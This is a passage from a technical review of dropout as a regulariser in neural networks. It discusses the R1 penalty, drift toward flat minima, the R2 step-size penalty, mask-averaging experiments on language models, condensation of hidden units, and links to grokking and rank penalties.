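|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
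| 10% | 0.111 | 100 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Label noise is even slower in full-batch training, because the independent errors on N examples partly average out, which multiplies the number of steps by N. R1 has no such factor, because it is the average of a penalty that dropout imposes on every example.

Label noise and dropout also move the weights to different places. At an exact fit, label noise pushes the weights straight off the zero-loss set, and the data loss pulls them back. Where the valley's width varies along the set, this repeated movement gradually carries the weights toward the wider part. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived this drift, which lowers the Hessian trace. As the previous section explained, a lower R1 does not guarantee a lower trace, so label noise is more directly connected to flatness than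 dropout is, though it is much slower.

Two other papers support this account of label noise. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that training with label noise reaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness, even if it starts at a minimum with zero error. Earlier work showed only a small local movement away from such a minimum. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves, under further assumptions, that label noise brings the trace close to its lowest value on the set in a number of steps proportional to 1/α².

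Minibatch noise produces no drift on either time scale, because it disappears at an exact fit, where every example's gradient is zero. Shalova and colleagues prove this for a slightly modified version of minibatch training that includes each example independently at random, so the batch size varies. They also show that adding minibatches to dropout leaves the regulariser unchanged. Most people train with both, and the theory then implies that dropout alone determines the direction of the drift.

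Minibatch noise can still influence flatness. It can affect which part of the zero-loss set the weights reach first, and the proof assumes a vanishing learning rate. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, studies a continuous-time model in which minibatch-like noise favours flat minima, in a particular sense of "flat" and within a certain range of noise. So the experiments by Keskar and colleagues, in which small batches led to flatter minima, are compatible with the absence of drift at small learning rates.

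### Where the analysis applies

The two phases are separate only if σ² is small. At a drop rate of 50%, σ² is 1, and the approach and the drift both take about 1/α steps. R1 then trades off against the data loss from the beginning, and the weights can settle well away from an exact fit. The formula for R1 still holds at this drop rate, but the weights no longer drift slowly along the zero-loss set.

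The proofs also require the zero-loss set to be smooth and the loss to have a minimum curvature in every direction that leads off it. Shalova and colleagues use a smooth version of the ReLU, equal to x × e^(−1/x) for positive x. For ordinary ReLU units, the results hold within regions of weight space where no unit switches between active and inactive on any training example, but a long drift could cross from one region to another.

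The proof covers the usual on-off masks for networks with one hidden layer, but only normally distributed noise for deeper networks. On-off masks are harder to handle there because lowering the drop rate makes drops rarer but not smaller, since a dropped unit still loses its whole output. With a 1% drop rate, the averages of ηⱼ² and |ηⱼ|³ are both about 0.01, so the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion do not shrink relative to the second-order term. With one hidden layer and squared loss, there are no higher-order terms.

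They solve this problem for DropConnect. On the zero-loss set, its regulariser is the sum of the losses that result from setting each weight to zero in turn. A similar formula, with units in place of weights, seems likely to hold for dropout in deep networks, but they don't prove it.

The results for dropout are also limited to squared loss, while most classifiers use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, so gradient descent keeps moving the weights even without dropout. For a large margin m between two classes, the loss on an example is about e⁻ᵐ. In Wager and colleagues' approximation, the dropout penalty is about e⁻ᵐ times half the variance that dropout adds to the margin. The same small factor multiplies both, so the data loss does not become negligible relative to the penalty. Dropout can still change the direction in which the weights move, but this analysis does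 not predict where they go or how fast.

### Very wide networks

R1 weakens as a network gets wider. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, study this effect in networks with one hidden layer and squared loss as the width n goes to infinity. The network's output is the average of its units' outputs, and the learning rate is scaled accordingly. They find that the penalty remains in the limit only if the scaled learning rate is at most of order 1/n and the keep probability is of order 1/n. Only a few units would then be on at each step, and training would be impractically slow. They suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss if it is useful.

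This result covers a fixed amount of training time, so it does not rule out a slower drift. In the paper's formula for a single step, the penalty moves each unit by an amount proportional to τσ²/n, where τ is the scaled learning rate. A noticeable drift should therefore take about n/(τσ²) steps. With n = 1,000 units, τ = 0.01 and a 10% drop rate, this is 900,000 steps, which is longer than many training runs.

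At larger learning rates, dropout in a very wide network acts like gradient descent that computes the full network's gradient but updates only a random selection of units. This randomness can affect training before the network reaches an exact fit, but it can't move the weights at that point because the full gradient is zero. Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, applying the dropout masks only to the gradients. The network performed almost as well as with ordinary dropout, which suggests that much of the benefit in this case did not depend on R1. However, they used logistic loss, so the network never reached an exact fit.

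### Switching dropout on after 200,000 steps

Zhang and Xu tested whether dropout can move the weights of a network that already fits its data. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) on points from the curve tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6). They minimised only the data loss for the first 200,000 steps, by which point it was small. They then continued from the same weights twice, once with dropout at a keep probability of 0.9 and once without dropout but with R1 added to the loss.

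In both cases the network left its solution and found another, with a different output curve and with the hidden units' input weights clustered in a few directions. R1 contains no randomness, so the network did not need randomness to leave the first solution.

Zhang and Xu describe this as escaping from a minimum. According to the theory, though, there may be no barrier to escape over, because the first solution lies on a connected surface of near-perfect fits and the weights can move along that surface towards lower R1.

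They also trained the same kind of network with minibatches of two examples and no dropout. Its input weights showed no significant clustering, as one would expect if minibatch noise fades near an exact fit. But this was a separate run that used small batches from the start, so we cannot tell from it what would have happened if they had switched to small batches after 200,000 steps.

The experiment meets several of the theory's conditions, including squared loss, a smooth activation function, one hidden layer and a fairly low drop rate. The main difference is that Zhang and Xu used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Near an exact fit, where all gradients are tiny, Adam enlarges the steps, so the drift could take far fewer than 1/(ασ²) steps. Adam also changes the direction of the steps, so the network may not end where gradient descent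 would have taken it. The experiment therefore agrees with the theory only qualitatively.

The starting weights may also have made the change larger. Zhang and Xu again chose large ones, which plain training leaves close to their initial values, so R1 can fall a long way once dropout starts. It might fall less in a network with smaller starting weights. For this experiment, Zhang and Xu plot the loss, the output curves and the weights, but not the flatness of the two solutions.

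### Dropout and grokking

In some networks, accuracy on new data improves long after the training loss has stopped falling, which researchers call grokking. Weights that keep drifting after the network fits its training data could cause this. Most explanations involve weight decay, which also produces a fast phase and a slow one. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that with a small weight decay λ, the weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along the set of solutions, and their squared length falls.

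Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result and illustrates it with a model small enough to follow by hand. The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. The zero-loss set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach a point near (0, 2), where the model fits the example but does not add other numbers correctly. Weight decay then moves them along the line to about (1, 1), where the model can add any two numbers. The training loss is very low after about 10 steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred steps to become very low. With less weight decay, the weights stay closer to the line but take longer to reach (1, 1).

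In this model, dropout on the two inputs would add the same penalty to the average loss as weight decay. Musat's weight decay of 0.1 corresponds to a drop rate of about 9%, so dropout should also move the weights to about (1, 1), with some random variation around the path. In networks with hidden layers the two penalties differ, because rescaling a unit changes the length of the weights but not R1.

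Musat also trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and compared the direction of each update with the direction along the zero-loss set that reduces the weight norm fastest. The two directions were closest while test performance was improving. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for dropout and R1.

The existing experiments on dropout and grokking show only that dropout can shorten the delay before generalisation. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) trained networks to sort patterns from a simple model of magnetism by their energy. A drop rate of 4% was enough to speed up generalisation and so suppress grokking. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) cites an earlier finding that dropout can accelerate generalisation but with more variation between runs. Its own experiments on modular addition use dropout mainly to test how robust the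 trained network's accuracy is when units are switched off.

A drift towards smaller R1 could shorten the delay, but so could R1's effect on the early phase of training. Because of that early effect, a network that uses dropout from the start may never reach the poor fit that it would otherwise have to leave. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let a network memorise its training data without weight decay, and only then switch dropout on. If drift along the zero-loss set causes the improvement, the delay before test accuracy rises should roughly double each time σ² is halved.

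## Does the added penalty or the random noise do the work?

The penalty R1 accounts for most of dropout's benefit in the experiments that separate it from the noise, but the noise can add a good deal. In a small digit classifier, Zhang and Xu got almost all of dropout's benefit from R1 alone. In small language models, Wei and colleagues lost between 16% and 37% of the benefit when they removed most of the noise. The only direct comparison of flatness favours R1. Dropout's noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, which could also lead training to flatter minima, but the measurements so far don't show this.

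### A second penalty from the step size

Besides R1, Zhang and Xu derive a gradient-norm penalty, R2, which comes from the size of the training steps. Because gradient descent takes straight steps, it ends up in a slightly different place from gradient flow. Suppose the loss is ½w², the weight w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step takes w to 0.9, but gradient flow over the same time takes it to e^−0.1 = 0.9048. Adding a quarter of the learning rate times the squared slope changes the loss to 0.525w². Gradient flow then reaches e^−0.105 = 0.9003, which almost closes the gap.

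Zhang and Xu apply this correction to the loss under each dropout mask and average the result over all masks:

R2 = (ε/4) × average of |g|²,

where ε is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the dropout-on loss under one mask. Training then approximately follows gradient flow on the data loss plus R1 plus R2. Since R2 penalises large gradients, it favours flat regions directly.

In the four-unit example from the first section, the squared gradient for the output weights averages 5.6 over the sixteen masks. R2 is therefore 0.007 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 0.07 at 0.05, while R1 is 0.14 at both.

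### Four losses on 1,000 digits

To compare the two penalties, Zhang and Xu reused the full-batch set-up from their test of R1, with 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 MNIST images. They again varied the keep probability and tried learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005. In four of the runs, they added one penalty to the data loss or subtracted one from the dropout loss. They estimated R2 from a single mask at each step.

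| Training objective | R1 | R2 | Random masks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss + R1 | Yes | No | No | Almost the same as dropout |
| Dropout loss − R2 | Yes | Cancelled | Yes | Almost the same as dropout |
| Data loss + R2 | No | Yes | Only in R2 | Slightly above the data loss alone |
| Dropout loss − R1 | Cancelled | Yes | Yes | Slightly above the data loss alone |

The first and last rows are the most informative. Training on the data loss plus R1, which involves no randomness, nearly matched dropout, as in the earlier test. Subtracting R1 from the dropout loss removes dropout's main penalty but keeps all of its noise. Averaged over masks, the resulting loss equals the data loss, but its gradients vary from mask to mask exactly as they do in ordinary dropout, because R1 contains no randomness. The network trained on this loss did only slightly better than one trained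 without dropout.

However, the training runs may have been too short for the noise to have a noticeable effect. By the estimates in the previous section, random fluctuations need about 40,000 steps to have one at a learning rate of 0.005 and a keep probability of 0.5, compared with 200 for the drift due to R1. At a learning rate of 0.05, the fluctuations need only about 400. Zhang and Xu do not state how many steps they took.

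They compared flatness by drawing a straight line between two trained networks and plotting the data loss along it. The network near which the loss rises more slowly is in the flatter minimum along that line. The networks trained with R1 were flatter than those trained with R2. The loss stayed near zero along the whole line between the two kinds of network trained with R1, so they may lie in the same low-loss region. The same was true of the two kinds trained with R2.

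This supports R1 as the source of the flatness, but each plot covers only one direction and does not correct for the size of the weights. The only learning rate listed for these plots is also 0.005, which gives R2 a coefficient of 0.00125, so R2 was unlikely to flatten anything.

### Averaging over masks

Wei and colleagues used a different method, which reduces noise without changing the average loss. For each training example, they drew k dropout masks instead of one and averaged the k losses before computing the gradient. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but divides the variance due to the masks by k. If only the average loss mattered, k should make no difference.

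They tested this on LSTM language models with a keep probability of 0.6, applying dropout to several layers and to individual weights. The table lists the best perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per example | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per example | 83.82 | 95.91 |
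| Dropout, 1 mask per example (standard) | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, 8 masks, with approximate noise added | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Approximate penalty, no dropout | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Approximate penalty and noise, no dropout | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Perplexity got worse as k increased, so the noise helped. But even with 32 masks, dropout kept 63% of its improvement in average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Penn Treebank and 84% on WikiText-2.

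To check that the missing noise was responsible, Wei and colleagues restored it. They drew two more masks, subtracted one gradient from the other, multiplied the difference by √(½(1 − 1/k)), and added the result to the averaged gradient. The difference is zero on average, so it adds only noise, and the factor makes that noise replace the variance that averaging removed. With k = 4, this brought performance back to the level of standard dropout.

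They also replaced the difference with a formula for the noise, based on a first-order estimate of how each mask changes the loss. With eight masks, this noise again restored nearly all of the performance on Penn Treebank and all of it on WikiText-2. Without switching off any units, the approximate penalty and noise together did at least as well as dropout.

The row for the approximate penalty alone still includes some noise. Calculating the penalty over a whole vocabulary is too slow, so Wei and colleagues estimated it by drawing one word at random from the model's predictions. With eight samples instead of one, perplexity hardly changed on Penn Treebank (84.27) but rose to 94.73 on WikiText-2, so some of the penalty's apparent benefit there may come from sampling noise.

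Gradient clipping complicates the explanation. The LSTM runs used minibatch gradient descent with a learning rate of 30 and clipped gradients at a threshold of 0.35. Suppose clipping shortens any longer gradient to 0.35, the average gradient has length 0.3, and the noise adds 0.4 at a right angle to it. The noisy gradient then has length 0.5, so clipping multiplies it by 0.7 and leaves only 0.21 in the direction of the average gradient. If averaging over many masks removes the noise, the full 0.3 remains. More masks could therefore mean larger average steps, even though the average gradient before clipping is the same. Adding the noise back would also reverse this effect, so the repair experiment can't rule it out.

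Wei and colleagues' results show what the noise adds when the penalty is already present. The noise could be much less useful without the penalty. Zhang and Xu trained with the noise alone by subtracting R1, but Wei and colleagues did not.

### Larger datasets

The benefit of noise disappeared when Wei and colleagues moved from WikiText-2, which has 2.1 million tokens, to WikiText-103, which has about 103 million. On the larger dataset, they trained Transformer-XL, a transformer for long texts, and a QRNN, a faster alternative to the LSTM.

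| Masks per example | Transformer-XL, all data | Transformer-XL, one fifth of the data | QRNN, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.39 | 46.05 | 34.24 |
| 2 | 23.13 | 46.07 | 33.35 |
| 4 | 23.14 | 47.40 | 32.74 |
| 8 | Not tested | Not tested | 32.78 |

On the full dataset, removing the noise slightly improved the Transformer-XL and improved the QRNN by about 1.5 points. Dropout still helped, since the Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 29.45 without it. The approximate penalty alone lowered this to 24.12, which is most of the improvement that standard dropout gives.

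Wei and colleagues conclude that the size of the dataset matters more than the architecture. In runs with the same architecture on one fifth of the data, four masks were worse than one, which supports this. However, two masks made no difference there, and the table gives single values without error bars. The Transformer-XL also had a keep probability p of 0.9, which makes the masks' variance, (1 − p)/p, a sixth of its value in the LSTM experiments, so there was less noise to remove.

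### Dropout as a differential equation

Zhang and Xu had earlier favoured an explanation based on noise. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues argued that noise of equal strength in every direction can help training leave a minimum but doesn't reliably improve generalisation. They therefore looked for a special structure in dropout's noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* develops this idea with a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a quantity that moves along a slope while random shocks push it around:

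dΘ = −∇L dt + √ε Σ^½ dW.

Here Θ is the weights and L is the data loss plus R1. Σ is the covariance matrix of the dropout gradient, which gives the variance of the noise in every direction, and dW is a small, normally distributed random increment. The first term is the drift, and the second is the update noise. Over one training step of duration ε, the noise has covariance ε²Σ.

The paper proves that this equation approximates dropout for networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The approximation holds for averages over many runs, not for individual paths. For any sufficiently smooth and bounded function of the weights, the averages under dropout and under the equation differ by at most a constant times ε. A second version of the equation, with a corrected drift, reduces this bound to a constant times ε².

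The theorem assumes that the weights don't grow too large on average, which the paper can guarantee only for a short training time. The constants also grow exponentially with time. The theorem is not about flatness, and the effect of the noise over a fixed training time shrinks with ε, so the result does not establish that noise leads to flat minima in the long run.

In experiments, the equation remained accurate even at large learning rates. The paper compares dropout with a simulation of the equation and with gradient descent on L without noise. To keep the covariance matrix manageable, these runs used 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and a network with only 40 hidden units. At a learning rate of 0.005 and a keep probability of 0.9, all three methods gave nearly the same test loss and accuracy.

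At a learning rate of 1 and a keep probability of 0.3, noise-free gradient descent was less accurate for most of training than the worst of the six runs with noise. So R1 was not enough to reproduce dropout here, although the task closely resembled the one in the four-loss experiment. The strength of the noise per unit of training time is roughly proportional to ε(1 − p)/p, which is 4,200 times larger here than in the first setting. Both the learning rate and the keep probability changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

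### Is the noise larger where the loss is sharper?

Noise can favour flat minima if it is strongest in sharp directions, because it would then be harder for training to settle in a sharp minimum. A random change to the weights in a sharp direction raises the loss a lot and may carry them out of the minimum, while a change of the same size in a flat direction has little effect on the loss.

The theoretical argument for this pattern is an approximation. Near an exact fit, the paper estimates the Hessian H of the average dropout-on loss and the noise covariance Σ as

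H ≈ average over i of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λ Σⱼ gᵢⱼgᵢⱼᵀ)

Σ ≈ average over i of vᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ,

where λ = (1 − p)/p as before, and Σⱼ is an ordinary sum over hidden units. The vector gᵢ is the slope of the network's output on training example i with respect to the weights, and gᵢⱼ is unit j's part of it. The number vᵢ is the variance that dropout adds to the prediction. Both matrices contain gᵢgᵢᵀ, so directions that strongly affect the predictions have both high curvature and strong noise.

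The average of vᵢ is exactly twice R1, so lowering this penalty also tends to weaken the noise near an exact fit.

The estimate of Σ can be rough. In the four-unit example, it gives a total variance of 2.8 for the output weights, when the true value is 5.08. It also differs when there are many training examples. In the theory, the same mask applies to all the examples at each step, so their gradients can partly cancel, whereas the approximate formula adds up their squares.

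The evidence for alignment therefore rests mainly on measurements. The first version of *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, from 2023, calculates Tr(HΣ), the trace of the product of the two matrices. Near a minimum, the noise in one step raises the loss by about ½ε² × Tr(HΣ) on average. The paper compares this trace with its value for noise of the same total variance spread equally over all directions.

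Suppose the loss has curvatures 9 and 1 along two directions, and the noise has variances 0.9 and 0.1 along them. Then Tr(HΣ) is 9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 8.2. Equal noise with the same total variance has a variance of 0.5 in each direction, which gives 5. In a digit classifier trained on 10,000 images, Tr(HΣ) was much larger for dropout's noise than for equal noise throughout training, at every learning rate and keep probability tested.

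The 2024 version replaces this test with the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 when they are proportional. The similarity was above 0.85 in the digit classifier and above 0.7 in VGG-16, a larger image classifier. For random matrices with the same eigenvalues, it averaged 0.0008. Noise that is equal in every direction would be a harder comparison, but dropout's similarity would probably still be higher. If nine equal eigenvalues made up the whole Hessian of a layer with 2,500 weights, equal noise would have a similarity of only 0.06.

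The third measurement was of gradient variance in individual directions. Zhang, Xu and their colleagues trained the digit classifier until its loss was near zero, froze the weights, and computed the gradient under many different dropout masks. The variance along each Hessian eigenvector was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue, which measures the curvature in that direction. The variance was also larger in directions with low interval flatness, but this relationship was less regular. If variance is proportional to curvature and the loss is quadratic, halving the interval flatness should multiply the variance by four. The fitted slope for the digit classifier implies a factor of only about 2.5.

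These measurements cover only part of each network, and they show an association rather than a causal effect. Earlier studies found similar alignment for minibatch noise, so the pattern is not unique to dropout. A stronger test would be to train networks on the data loss plus R1, add either aligned noise or noise of the same strength that is equal in all directions, and compare the flatness of the solutions.

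The 2024 version includes one comparison of Hessian traces between training methods. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 500 units, trained with minibatches of 128, the trace was lower with dropout than without it throughout training. The trace with dropout was also lower than in a network trained with random noise on its weights, a method known to penalise the trace. This is further evidence that dropout flattens the loss, although rescaling can change this measure of flatness. The comparison does not show whether R1 or the noise causes the flattening, because ordinary dropout includes both.

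### Two forms of the second-order correction

The corrected drift in the differential equation looks like R2 but differs from it in one respect. R2 takes the gradient under each mask, squares it and then averages. The drift takes the average gradient first and then squares it:

- Zhang and Xu's R2 is (ε/4) × average of |g|².
- The correction in the drift is (ε/4) × |average of g|².

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so R2 exceeds (ε/4) × |average of g|² by (ε/4) × Tr(Σ). In the four-unit example, the average of |g|² is 5.6 and |average of g|² is 0.52. The difference is 5.08, so noise accounts for 91% of R2. At any minimum of the data loss plus R1, the average gradient is zero, so R2 comes entirely from the noise variance.

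The average movement in one dropout step is exactly a gradient step on the data loss plus R1, whatever the variance of the noise. The squared average gradient is therefore the right correction for the average path. R2 can still describe a typical run better. Take a single unit with output 1 and output weight w, let the right answer be 0, and set the keep probability to 0.5 and the learning rate to 0.05. A step with the unit on multiplies w by 0.8, and a step with the unit off leaves it unchanged. Starting from w = 1, the results after ten steps are:

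| | Value of w |
|---|---|
| Average over all possible runs | 0.349 |
| Gradient flow with the squared average gradient | 0.350 |
| Median run | 0.328 |
| Gradient flow with R2 | 0.333 |

The full differential equation also has a median of 0.333, because its noise term lowers the typical value without changing the average. R2 thus includes as a penalty something that appears as noise in the differential equation.

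This changes what the four-loss experiment tests. Adding R2 to the data loss explicitly penalises the variance of dropout's noise. Subtracting R2 from the dropout loss removes that penalty but leaves the noise, so it does not test R1 alone. The cleanest comparison is between ordinary dropout and gradient descent on the data loss plus R1 at the same learning rate. Gradient descent produces the squared-average correction by itself because its steps have a finite size. The two methods therefore have the same drift up to second order and differ only in their noise.

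Zhang and Xu tested R2 separately with VGG-9 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained one set of networks with dropout at different learning rates. For another set, they fixed the learning rate at 0.005 and added λ/4 times the squared gradient to the dropout loss, varying λ as a free coefficient. Test accuracy peaked at similar values of the learning rate and λ. When λ in the second set equalled the learning rate in the first, the ratio of the average loss to the average squared gradient was also similar. A penalty on the squared gradient can therefore reproduce part of the effect of a larger learning rate, but the experiment does not show whether the average gradient or its variance is responsible.

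### Why do the results differ?

The amount of noise is probably a large part of the explanation. Standard dropout draws a separate mask for every training example, so the noise partly averages out within a batch. If Zhang and Xu did this with their 1,000 images, each step averaged over 1,000 masks. The Penn Treebank runs used batches of 20, so they would need k = 50 to average over as many masks. That is larger than any k Wei and colleagues tried, so the four-loss experiment would have had little noise left to help. R2 would also contain little noise variance. With 1,000 identical copies of the four-unit example and separate masks, noise would account for only about 1% of R2.

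The differential equation instead uses one mask for all the examples. If the experiments with 1,000 shrunken digits did the same, the shared mask, along with the high learning rate and low keep probability, would help explain why noise mattered there.

The learning rate matters because the noise acts more slowly than R1 when steps are small. But the learning rates in the two sets of experiments are hard to compare, since the LSTM runs used a different loss and clipped their gradients. The optimiser may also matter, since the QRNN, which did better with less noise, used Adam, while the LSTMs used plain minibatch gradient descent. The dataset and architecture also differed, so the QRNN's result can't be attributed to Adam.

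The task could also make a difference. The LSTMs predicted words with cross-entropy loss and had dropout in many places, whereas the digit classifier had one hidden layer with dropout. But the language-model results also varied with the amount of data, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

Wei and colleagues measured perplexity but not flatness, so the noise in their models may have improved predictions without leading to flatter minima. Zhang and Xu measured both accuracy and flatness, but the noise in their setting was probably weak. Repeating the averaged-mask experiment with a flatness measure, at several learning rates and without gradient clipping, would directly test whether noise leads to flatter minima.

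## Does dropout make the learned function simpler?

Dropout often makes the learned function simpler in small networks, but there is much less evidence for larger ones. Zhang and Xu found that hidden units trained with dropout cluster into a few groups, so a network with 1,000 units can act like a much narrower one. They trace this to R1 and prove part of the connection for networks with a single input. Other researchers have shown that the dropout penalty limits the complexity of linear networks and of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. These arguments don't rely on flatness, so dropout could improve test accuracy even if flat minima themselves had no benefit.

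### Why R1 makes units alike

A hidden unit's input weights and bias form a vector. If the vectors of two ReLU units point in the same direction, one unit can replace both. For example, ReLU(2x − 2) + 3 × ReLU(x − 1) equals 5 × ReLU(x − 1). Condensation is the clustering of these vectors into a few directions.

Zhang and Xu explain the effect of R1 with two ReLU units and two training points. Suppose the right answers are 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. Both of these networks fit them exactly:

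| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | ReLU(2 − x) and 2 × ReLU(x − 1) | ½ × ReLU(x), twice |
| Contributions at x = 1 and x = 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1) |
| Sum of squared contributions | 5 | 2.5 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 4 | 3 |

R1 is proportional to the sum of squares, so it favours network B. In general, let o be the list of right answers. At a perfect fit, the two units' contributions must be ½o + d and ½o − d for some list d, and their squares sum to ½|o|² + 2|d|². This is smallest when d is zero, meaning that the units contribute the same amount on every example. If both units are active at both points, equal contributions also mean that their input weights have the same direction, because two points determine a straight line.

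The last step requires enough data. Zhang and Xu note that dropout causes no condensation when there is only one training example, since units with different directions can make the same contribution to the output on that example. A similar problem can arise when units have many inputs. If a unit has 784 inputs but is active on only 200 training images, its outputs on those images do not determine its direction.

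This also explains how R1 can spread the output evenly over many units and still leave only a few directions. Suppose the units form groups, each with its own direction. Let V be the length of the list of a group's total contributions to the training examples. If k units share the group's work equally, their squared contributions add up to V²/k. With m units in all, the best division gives each group a number of units proportional to its V, and the total becomes

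(V₁ + V₂ + …)²/m.

With 1,000 units, the penalty is 0.009 for network A's function, which needs groups of lengths 1 and 2, and 0.005 for network B's, which needs one group of length √5. Adding units reduces both penalties, but B's stays lower. Splitting a contribution into parts that point in different directions always increases the sum of the lengths, so R1 favours few groups with many units in each.

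### Fewer bends and merged kinks

Zhang and Xu's Theorem 1 makes part of this argument precise for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and each unit has its kink where it switches on or off. A convexity change is a point where the graph goes from bending upwards to bending downwards, or the reverse. The network in the theorem also has a straight-line term, ax + b, which R1 does not penalise.

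Suppose the network fits its training data exactly. According to the theorem, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can lower R1 without spoiling the fit if either of these conditions holds:

- The network could fit the data with fewer convexity changes between the first and last training points.
- Two units that are active on the same side of their kinks have different kinks in the same gap between neighbouring training points. (The proof leaves out the gaps at the two ends, where a unit may be active on only one example.)

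For example, let the training inputs be −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let two of the units be ReLU(x − 0.2) and ReLU(x − 0.8). They contribute 0.8 and 0.2 at x = 1, and 1.8 and 1.2 at x = 2. Moving both kinks to 0.5 leaves every training prediction unchanged but lowers the sum of their squared contributions from 5.36 to 5. The graph now has one kink between 0 and 1 instead of two.

A perfect fit with an unnecessary wiggle is therefore never a local minimum of R1. But the theorem does not prove that gradient descent reaches a local minimum of R1, and it does not cover images or other data with many inputs. Zhang and Xu expect a similar result for other activation functions but leave it to future work. The straight-line term is probably not essential, since networks without it also condensed in their experiments.

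### Condensation in trained networks

Their clearest experiments fit the curve from the switching experiment, tanh(x − 6) + tanh(x + 6), with networks of 1,000 tanh units. Without dropout, the network fitted the training points, but its output oscillated between them, and its weights stayed close to their starting values. With a keep probability of 0.9, the output was smoother, and the weights that had not shrunk to zero clustered in several directions. The same happened in networks with a second hidden layer.

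The earlier run with minibatches and no dropout showed no such clustering, but its noise differed from dropout's in strength as well as structure.

Zhang and Xu also trained a network with ten inputs and 100 hidden units on 30 examples generated by a single tanh unit. With dropout at a keep probability of 0.5, the hidden units ended up with only two directions, whereas without dropout they did not cluster.

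They measured the "effective ratio" of a larger network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. To calculate it, they find the smallest set of directions such that every unit's input weights lie within about 18 degrees of at least one of them, then divide the number of directions by the number of units. If 64 filters needed 16 directions, the ratio would be 0.25. In the two convolutional layers they plotted, the ratio tended to be lower with dropout. This is the only test of the effect on a standard image classifier, and they do not give the accuracy of these networks. The result therefore shows some condensation outside toy problems but does not connect it to better predictions.

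### Learning from about six examples

A simpler function should need fewer training examples, and Zhang and Xu tested this with the same curve. Two tanh units, with six parameters in total, can produce it exactly. The network they trained had 1,000 hidden units and about 3,000 parameters. They varied the number of training examples and the drop rate, and averaged the test error over ten random starting points.

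The network generalised well with dropout once it had more than six examples, but badly without dropout. The number of examples needed therefore seemed to depend on the complexity of the curve, not the size of the network.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, describe a more general "optimistic estimate" of how much data a network needs. The estimate depends on the smallest width at which a network can represent the target function, so making the network wider does not increase it. This amount of data could be enough if training finds a condensed solution. The estimate is hard to test on photographs or text because nobody knows how small a network could represent the target function.

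The baseline is again weak, because Zhang and Xu deliberately chose large starting weights, with which plain gradient descent does not condense. Xu and colleagues report that small starting weights lead to condensation without dropout. In one example, an image network with a single convolutional layer and tiny starting weights reached 100% training accuracy and 97.6% test accuracy on MNIST, and its filters converged towards two opposite directions. A network with small starting weights would be a useful third case in the six-example experiment. If it also learned the curve from about six examples, this would suggest that condensation matters more than the method that causes it.

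Dropout may still have a practical advantage, because training from very small weights is slow. In the overview's comparison, a network with dropout and ordinary starting weights reached a low loss sooner than one with small starting weights and no dropout.

### How far does condensation go?

Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency whose strength depends on the training settings, and say researchers do not yet fully understand it. It also varies between layers of the same network, as in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, where the last convolutional layer was clearly condensed but the first was not.

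One can test how narrow a network has effectively become by merging the units that share a direction and adding up their output weights. In a fully condensed network, this leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues warn that merging can harm a network that is only partly condensed, although further training can reduce the damage.

The best evidence that condensation goes with better generalisation in transformers comes from experiments that varied the size of the starting weights, not dropout. In a task the overview describes, transformers trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of four simple arithmetic functions, then had to solve the other two. Those with large starting weights only memorised the training data, while those with small ones solved the new pairs and had more condensed weights. This shows only a correlation between condensation and generalisation, because smaller starting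 weights also change other aspects of training. The overview also cites an example by Boursier and Flammarion in which condensation does harm, because early clustering prevents a network from converging well later.

### A penalty on rank in linear networks

A function can also be called simple if it has a small norm, which is a measure of its overall size. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, used a norm to study dropout in linear networks with squared loss. A linear network has no ReLU or other non-linear function between its layers, so it multiplies the input by a single matrix M. The singular values of M are the strengths of its separate input–output patterns, and the rank of M is the number of patterns with non-zero strength. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

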